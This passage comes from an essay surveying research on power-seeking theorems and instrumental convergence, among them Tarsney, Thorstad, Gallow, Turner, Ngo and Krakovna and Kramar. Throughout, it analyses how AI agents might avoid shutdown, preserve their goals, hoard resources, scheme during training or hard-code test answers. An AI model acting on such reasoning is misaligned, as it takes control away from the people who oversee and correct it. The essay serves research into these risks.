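| Relation | When position A gives more power than position B | What Tarsney proves |
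|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so A extends them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's set | Strict, not absolute |

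The results for inclusion and interiority matter most for written objectives because their reasoning applies to each goal separately, whether someone chose it or drew it at random. If A offers everything B offers, no goal does worse from A. If B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, every goal that prefers some outcome to another does strictly better from A, because the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The relabelling results depend on the symmetric distribution, so they have the same problem as the orbit counts.

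The interiority result also shows that an agent may accept risks to gain power. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely from position B, while at position A the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to one half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.625, because at A the agent would favor the best outcome. The agent would therefore try to move from B to A even if the attempt had up to a 20% chance of leaving it with the worst outcome. Tarsney shows that an agent with any goal that is not wholly indifferent between outcomes will accept such a risk if it is small enough.

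Survival fits this account if an agent that stays alive could do nothing and produce the same lottery as if it had died. Free information fits too, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney finds the case for resources weaker, because the assumption that money or computing power helps with every possible end is an idealisation. He also accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off an option that another action would have left open.

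Relabelling lets him compare more choices, but extra lotteries do not always make a position more attractive. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower lotteries, so going down counts as giving more power under permuted inclusion. Yet an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

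For some pairs of positions, no ranking predicts which one random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and get the other nine with equal probability. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth gets a utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first position and 1/4 from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem, because which position is better depends on whether the agents are easy or hard to please.

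Someone who knows the written objective can often settle such a case by calculation. Preventing one disaster takes different abilities from achieving one rare success, though people might call both kinds of ability power.

The ranking problem largely disappears when an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, since expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries do. But an agent may still not think such power is worth trying for. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.3 from leaving things alone should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is much less predictive in a world like today's,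 where even the most powerful individuals cannot come close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

In Tarsney's sense of power, an agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. His example is a group of friends so deferential that any one of them could choose the pizza toppings for everyone. When people want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly competitive. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, and he leaves open the possibility that these systems might predictably lack an interest in power.

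### Objectives that leave something out

A familiar mistake in writing an objective is to leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mistake. In the model, a person values $L$ features of the world and always prefers more of each. Each feature has a minimum level, and a resource constraint limits how much of them can exist together. The robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of the features and always rewards more of each.

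If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the objective mentions, and score higher, so the final state would not have been the best available. The proof relies only on the objective leaving out features and on features competing for resources, so it applies to deliberately chosen objectives.

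Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose no level can fall below 0 and the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, it might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, but it eventually reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to keep optimising the objective.

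The loss in this example is limited because no feature can go below 0. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. If some omitted feature can also fall far enough, optimisation eventually brings utility below any given level, whichever algorithm the robot uses. The first condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up feature by feature, each feature always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature increases.

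In this basic version of the model, the person sets the objective once and cannot switch the robot off, and the robot doesn't gain power in Turner's or Tarsney's sense. A conclusion about power requires the further premise that the features omitted from the objective include people's control over the system, or over resources it could use. This is plausible for an objective like "fetch coffee". Control also matters for one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, which lets a person revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, but they note that the robot must not obstruct the revisions.

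Designers can also go wrong by including too much in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives slight credit to an instrumental goal. In its example, a common state has a true reward of 0, an instrumental goal has −1 and a terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in the common state, which lowers its average reward. If the written reward gives a small share of $M$ to the instrumental goal, the agent can earn an average of $M/20$ by staying at that goal for ever. The best policy under that reward never goes on to the terminal goal, and its true average reward is −1. A designer who rewarded a robot for gathering supplies as a sign of progress could make a similar mistake.

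### Several goals, and how much power

Even if power would help an agent achieve one goal, the agent might not seek it if it also has other goals, as Thorstad emphasizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An expected-utility model combines these goals into one total, and the agent seeks power only if doing so raises the total. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) infers directly from the goal of playing good chess that an agent should avoid being shut down. This follows only if nothing else the agent values counts against avoiding shutdown.

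The argument for power-seeking can apply just as strongly to an agent with several goals. A robot that values chess, checkers and a tidy garden can't pursue any of them while it is off, so all three give it a reason to stay on. The argument weakens when the agent has a goal that seeking power would damage, such as obeying its operator or protecting the people whose resources it would take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result implies that, to restrain the agent, such a goal must have enough weight that the agent would lose at least as much on it by seeking power as it would gain on its other goals. A more capable agent can do more with the same resources, so a goal that restrains a weak agent may not have enough weight to restrain a stronger one.

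Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think this dislike no more likely than an intrinsic liking for power, so a general tendency towards power could remain. This assumption is much less plausible for objectives that people write, since designers have obvious reasons to discourage power-seeking and few to reward it.

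A modest goal does not necessarily limit how much power an agent will seek. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected value. But even a small downside can stop this. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt, each check halves the remaining doubt, and the agent treats each check as being as bad as a 0.01% chance of failure. The seventh check would reduce the doubt by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the agent would stop after six. This limit works only if the agent's own objective includes the downside. If the checks run on other people's electricity and the objective covers only paperclips, the agent has no reason to stop at six.

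## Why counting reward functions may say little about the ones people write

Sceptics of the power-seeking theorems mostly accept the mathematics, but they object to using a count of reward functions to predict how agents that people design will behave. Some also doubt that avoiding shutdown or keeping options open, the behaviour the theorems cover, would lead an agent to take power from people.

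### From a useful means to a catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad splits instrumental convergence into three claims. Goal realisation says that some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of that claim don't establish it.

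He uses money as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he pursues some of it by working for a salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad objects that the theorems involve "premise shifting", which means proving a different claim from the one the argument needs. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it is no reason to expect an agent to try. POWER doesn't supply that reason either, because it measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

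He is right about what the theorems prove. Still, an agent that stops people from switching it off has already taken some control away from them, whatever its goal. How much further it would go depends on how much more power would help, and that varies among the objectives people write. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper on the risks of advanced AI, considers the objection that extreme power adds too little to be worth seeking, and answers that massive resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate resources would. That seems correct for a goal like calculating as many digits of π as possible. It fails for an agent in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, because hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

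### An agent that prefers to shut down

Thorstad's numerical example uses a small environment from the 2021 paper. From the starting state, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once inside a room, it can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either inner state, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to move on from the other. Thorstad gives shutdown a reward of 3, each inner state on the left 2, each inner state on the right 1, and the start and the entrances 0. He then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one other state.

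| Arrangement | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shut down |
| Swap with a state on the right | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Go right |
| Swap with a state on the left | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Go left |

These eight rewards have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For a perfectly patient agent, entering a room is strictly best in 1,210 of them, shutting down is strictly best in 321, and the two tie in the other 149. The theorem therefore holds for this orbit, even though the agent with the original rewards shuts down.

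Thorstad calls the shuffles "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the rewards it has, so the other arrangements don't influence what it does. He also considers a more charitable reading, on which the count shows that this agent is lucky. If its designers had built or trained it slightly differently, it might have ended up with one of the many arrangements that favour a room. But the model doesn't include designers or training, so we can't use it to tell which arrangements could easily have come about.

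Thorstad's analogy is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100, and if the values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding the options of blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500) gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them favour a crime. The share that favours crime rises from a half to three-quarters, but the chance that Thorstad will commit a crime hardly changes, because his values came from his genes and upbringing rather than a random draw.

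The theorems don't require rewards to be drawn at random. They hold for every orbit and for any beliefs about the agent's rewards, but that doesn't justify the forecast. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the agent has the original rewards in the table. She should then be at least 95% sure that shutting down is its best move. The theorem still applies to her beliefs. If she shuffled the states in them in every possible way, going right would be more likely to be optimal in at least as many of the resulting sets of beliefs as shutting down would. That gives her no reason to replace her actual beliefs with a shuffled set.

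### When designers get it wrong

In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems leave out the designers. He argued that a result about reward functions chosen without any judgement shows at most that designers should use judgement when choosing them. He granted that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but said that this needs a separate argument.

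There are such arguments, because people with good intentions can still write bad objectives. Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours, since that is the fastest way to run the trials. In a real case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the system wasn't touching the brick. The system flipped the red brick over instead, so that its bottom face was on top.

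These examples show that we can't simply trust designers' intentions, but they don't support counting over orbits. Both objectives fail because they leave something out, and neither is a shuffled version of what the designer meant. The objective in Russell's example is dangerous because it omits the welfare of the people in the trials, which we can see without considering shuffled rewards.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but it is unlikely to end civilisation. To be catastrophic, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achievable gains on it outweighed the disempowerment. He doubts that systems able to understand language would be so badly misaligned. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose its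 sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours.

The exchange is weak evidence about a more capable agent, since GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question and had no means of running the trial. An agent's understanding also doesn't correct a badly weighted objective. Suppose an objective gives one point for each patient cured and deducts 1,000 points for disempowering humanity. If disempowerment would lead to more than 1,000 extra cures, the best policy under that objective includes it. An agent could understand why this is wrong and still score higher by doing it. This example doesn't settle whether training on such an objective would produce an agent that cares only about the score.

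### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the threat may have an easy technical fix. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over entering either room.

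This tendency can be strong. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can settle in any of 100 states, 3 outside Dreamland and 97 inside it, and each state has a different reward. The best state is in Dreamland in 97% of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states.

This poses a dilemma for anyone who uses the count to predict what agents will do. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland to go to. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and would value each about as much as being switched off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 97 ways of counting sheep deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then having many other states and only one shutdown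 state in a model is little evidence that agents will avoid shutdown.

For written objectives, the second answer is clearly better. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee gets nothing in Dreamland, which has no coffee. It would stay out even if Dreamland had a million states, because a feature-based reward function assigns the same reward to duplicate states. So Dreamland wouldn't make the coffee robot safe, and the example doesn't show that shutdown avoidance is easy to fix. But Thorstad does establish that a modeller can reverse an orbit count by dividing a harmless outcome into more states, even when the division changes nothing the designer rewards.

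### The principle of indifference

Turning a count into a probability usually requires the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possible outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this principle is invalid. They criticise an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, there are "more" possible schemers because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a well-behaved system needs fairly specific ones.

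They say the principle works for dice because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. Applying it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest would imply that dice often land balanced on a corner. Applying it to only two possibilities, "it happens" and "it doesn't", would give every event a 50% chance.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord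 is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of questions about a "random" AI goal.

Orbits are more definite than this because they specify what to shuffle, but someone still has to decide what counts as a state. In the Pac-Man game with one death screen and two fruit endings, survival is best in two-thirds of arrangements. If the programmer draws four different death screens instead of one, survival is best in only one-third.

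Belrose and Pope's main evidence is an analogy with overfitting, where a neural network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen at random from all those that answer the 992 problems correctly would get about one in 20,000 of the others right. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on nearly every new problem, but networks trained this way do generalise.

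Networks can represent functions that do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and the settings of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training could end up at a bad network, but it almost always ends up at a good one.

In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes argued for counting specifications written as strings of bits instead, where a simple rule leaves more of the bits free. Among strings of ten bits, a rule that fixes three of them matches 128 strings, while a rule that fixes eight matches four. This count favours simple rules, so it predicts that networks will generalise. Byrnes thinks it still gives reason to worry, because the simplest goal an AI could have would almost certainly not be one we want. Another commenter asked what counting contributes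 once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very probably right.

Byrnes's reply refutes the claim that all counting arguments are unsound, but it doesn't justify counting every reward function in an orbit equally. An equal count gives a tidy reward function the same weight as each of its scrambled versions, and this kind of count wrongly predicts overfitting. Similarly, nearly every way of shuffling the answers in an addition table produces a wrong table, but almost all printed addition tables are right because the people who print them try to get the sums right.

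Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, which also depends on claims about how networks learn that they only sketch. The forum post is more moderate. Its author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The author replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs. The author added that we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces systems that won't kill us.

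### What random desires favour

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks what follows from it. He suspects that an agent trained for a task is likelier to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary thing, but he sets this aside. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are random, and they satisfy three conditions:

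- Every possible world has the same expected value.
- A world is as likely to fall short of that value by a given amount as to exceed it by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia values one world provides no information about how much it values another.

Gallow proves that for any two options in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options, though, some can be likelier than others to come out best. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for every world, then the spread of Sia's expected utility for an act $A$ is proportional to

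$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. This quantity is 1 when the outcome is certain and 1/2 when there are four equally likely outcomes. An uncertain act averages over several worlds, so its expected utility is usually middling and less often the highest or the lowest. Suppose Sia can choose one act with a certain outcome or either of two acts that each have four equally likely outcomes. The certain act is best about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%.

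So Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for 26 days and ends as soon as Sia takes one. Sia should wait on the first day unless that day's prize is its favourite, so the probability that it waits is 25 in 26.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. If Sia keeps them, it can choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. Sia may also care whether its desires change, so there are three relevant worlds, and it can reach two of them by keeping its desires. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the general principle behind this bias, arguing that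 instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow thinks all three biases only weakly support predictions of catastrophe, partly because an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. The biases also don't match the usual list of convergent goals. An agent that improves its own intelligence may find its future choices harder to predict, so the bias against chance could count against self-improvement. And a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

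Even an agent that prefers having more choices may risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so Sia is more likely to play, other things being equal.

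These results are a good reply to the claim that ignorance of an agent's desires is enough to predict catastrophe. They are much less informative about written objectives, because Gallow's third condition removes most of the structure that such objectives have. For example, an objective that counts calculated digits of π gives the same value to two worlds with a trillion digits each, even if the agent bought more computers in only one of them. In Gallow's model, the values of those two worlds are unrelated, so buying computers to help with the calculation has no general tendency to make the result more desirable.

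Gallow defends this feature of the model by arguing that real decisions include the act itself, and that Sia might prefer to keep calculating rather than take a break to gather resources. That is a fair point about an agent whose desires are unknown. But if someone has written an objective that counts only digits, we know that the break itself has no value under that objective. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow invited critics of his probability distribution to propose a better one. For written objectives, a better distribution would have to reflect which objectives people are likely to write, and neither his model nor an orbit contains that information.

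Tarsney, writing partly in answer to Gallow and Thorstad, argues that a default tendency can matter without making anything certain. He assumes that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, and that it is hard to be confident training has given an agent the right goals before it has had a chance to act in the world. If so, nobody should be extremely confident that a new agent lacks a tendency that most possible goals would produce. When the agent could do catastrophic harm, less confidence than that may not be enough.

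A bias toward catastrophe can matter even if catastrophe remains unlikely, because a 1% chance of losing something worth 1,000 outweighs a certain gain of 5. But the existence of a bias doesn't establish that the chance is as high as 1%. Making an outcome a thousand times more likely could raise its probability from one in a billion to one in a million, or from 0.05% to 50%, and these call for very different precautions. The starting probability depends on the reward functions designers write and what training does with them. Tarsney says it is unclear whether reliably removing undesirable tendencies from artificial agents will be hard.

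## Whether the written reward becomes the agent's goal

Most of the arguments so far treat the reward function that designers write as the goal of the agent they train. Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, came to think this is a mistake. If he is right, we could have a theorem that covers the exact reward function someone wrote and still know little about what the trained agent will try to do.

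### What reward does to a network

Turner made his case in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". It concerns policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network by making its rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest of these methods, a network with weights $w$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_w(a\mid s)$. For each action $a_t$ that the network takes, the algorithm changes the weights by

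$$\Delta w=\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from that point on and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward only multiplies it, so a large reward produces a large step in that direction and a negative reward produces a step the other way. The formula doesn't require the network to observe the reward, represent it or aim at it.

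Turner infers that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing rubbish, bins and gripper movements, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, and consider pressing it. Doing so would make the robot more likely to press it again, but a robot whose training has made it care about tidying has no reason to want that.

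Turner disputes the common argument that training, because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward, should produce an agent that wants reward. Training selects equally strongly, Turner argues, for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it didn't produce people who care only about genetic fitness.

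Turner advised researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximise, because he didn't expect training to produce an agent that maximises the written reward. On this view, researchers shouldn't predict a trained agent's behaviour from the policy that is optimal for its reward function. But the agent could still seek power. Turner expects the robot to leave the button alone partly because pressing it would change the robot's goals, an instrumental reason of the kind Omohundro described. Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, remarked that the AI would probably seek control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

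The essay's prediction that agents won't seek reward for its own sake is less secure than its account of the update. One participant in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even for policy gradients because of meta-learning, where training produces a network that can learn. If the rewarded behaviour changes from task to task and the network can observe its rewards, it can score well by finding out what earns reward and doing it.

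Turner also now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he explains that he used to expect agents to form other goals before they knew what reward was. But a language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the beginning. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the common failure in which a model games its instructions, for instance by hard-coding the answers to a programming test. Such a model may care about passing the test, or about something else that passing would bring, without valuing the reward signal itself.

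### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in an earlier online discussion. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent developed. He expected that a highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably acquire instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function, but that a network starting with random weights would probably get stuck in some mediocre behaviour and never learn to think in terms of goals. He also thought optimal policies were a poor guide to real agents. For example, the best arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably have us born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help predict what people do.

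Turner replied that researchers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He argued that anyone whose agent would be dangerous under that policy should therefore have a strong explanation of why training would stop at a safe policy instead. Ngo answered that almost none of these proofs cover neural networks. He said he knew next to nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but could still be sure that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

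Ngo argued that instrumental convergence concerns what agents do after training, in pursuit of goals they have learned. The goals that networks tend to learn may be very different from the full range of reward functions. He suggested that networks may easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan for outcomes. If so, agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals.

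At the time, Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified problem worth solving first. He later added a note to the discussion, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him had been a serious error. He still thought we could learn something interesting from the theorems about an agent that plans with an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a training reward.

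On 16 May 2023, Turner added a notice to one of his posts, which had extended the theorems to more realistic, feature-based rewards. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He explained that he had conflated reward with utility, that real policies aren't optimal, and that reward usually just supplies the gradients that change the network. He was less critical of the 2022 paper with Tadepalli, which he thought treated reward more realistically. Elsewhere he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He has since added disclaimers to the 2021 paper.

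This does not affect the proofs, but anyone who applies them to a trained agent has to explain why the agent's goal would be the reward function in the theorem. Ngo never concluded that trained agents would be harmless. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that many learned goals give an agent reasons to seek power. It adds that an agent with such a goal might behave well during training because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. The agent would then earn high reward, and the training updates would strengthen the goal that led it to behave well.

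### Agents that learned a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early demonstrations of agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward function gave no points for reaching the end of the level, but during training an agent that went there also got the coin.

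Their other main example is closer to power-seeking. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. It earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. The experimenters then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

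An optimal agent under the written reward would collect only as many keys as it could use, since detours delay opening the chests. The learned goal led the agent to gather more of a useful resource than the written reward would have. One small game can't show that this is a general tendency, and the CoinRun agent's goal of moving right has nothing to do with resources. But the keys example shows how training could lead an agent to pursue a means for its own sake, even when the designer gives no reward for it.

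More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent coped with coins anywhere in the level.

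*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisits keys and chests in a simpler grid world. An agent that wants only chests behaves almost the same as one that also values keys in levels with three keys and ten chests, but usually behaves differently in levels with ten keys and three chests. The paper proposes training for the smallest worst-case shortfall instead of the highest average reward. If an agent loses half its reward on one level in a thousand, its average falls by only 0.05%, so training on the average barely corrects the mistake. A worst-case measure counts the full loss on that level. Both methods need training levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, which are difficult to design if the designers haven't thought of the wrong goal.

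### Counting the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem on shutdown is the main attempt to re-establish the power-seeking result for learned goals. They follow Ngo in treating a goal as an internal representation of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. For simplicity, they represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the written one. As before, a goal counts as compatible only if the agent's actions in training were best under it. In CoinRun, the compatible goals include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

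The written reward affects this set only through the behaviour it produced in training. For states the agent never visited, it leaves the goal open. The argument for shutdown avoidance then goes as follows:

1. The agent finds itself in a new state from which it can't get back to any state seen in training. It can shut down, which leads to a state that it also never saw in training, or it can do something else.
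2. Suppose that some compatible goal makes shutting down best. Choose another unseen state to which the agent could keep returning, and swap that state's reward with the reward for shutdown. Because both states are unseen, the new goal still fits the training.
3. In this model shutdown pays once, while the other state pays on every visit. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. If $V$ is greater than 1 and shutdown was best before the swap, staying on is best after it.
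4. If the agent could keep returning to any of $n$ such states, each compatible goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour staying on.

For example, suppose shutdown has reward 6, the recurring state has reward 1, every other state has reward 0 and $V$ is 4. Before a common discount, shutting down yields 6 and staying on yields 4. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down yields 1 and staying on yields 24. The requirement that $V$ exceed 1 can be easy to meet. If the agent reaches the recurring state on its third step and returns to it every second step, $V$ is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds 1 once $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. With ten such states, at least ten-elevenths of the goals in each orbit favour staying on, ties aside.

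### How well the assumptions hold

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- States and actions are finite in number.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

Tarsney cautions that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

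Finiteness is the mildest of the six, since any computer simulation has finitely many states. Requiring a high discount rate is more restrictive, because an agent that cares only about its next few steps may have little use for a state it could revisit for years.

The assumption about negative rewards excludes many ordinary objectives, because designers often give an agent a small negative reward at every step to make it finish quickly. Suppose shutting down gives a one-time reward of 0, and the only alternative is to pass through two states and then stay in a third, with a reward of −1 per step in all three. Shutting down is best. If the rewards for shutdown and the third state are swapped, shutting down gives −1, while staying on gives −1 in each of the two states on the way and 0 after that. With a discount rate near 1, shutting down is still best. Adding 1 to every reward would remove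 the negative numbers, but it would also reward the agent for each extra step it stayed on, which changes the objective.

The result also depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. In Turner's 2021 model, an agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward forever. A very patient agent that can visit another state only every second step may then prefer shutdown both before and after the swap, so fewer states would count towards $n$.

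The listed assumption separating old and new states rules out routes from the new situation back to training, but not routes from training to the new situation. For example, a training room could have a door the agent never opened. If a swap put a large reward just behind that door, walking past it would no longer be best, so the new goal would not fit the training. The new goal would still fit if the agent had no such route, or if "best" meant only best among the things that happened in training.

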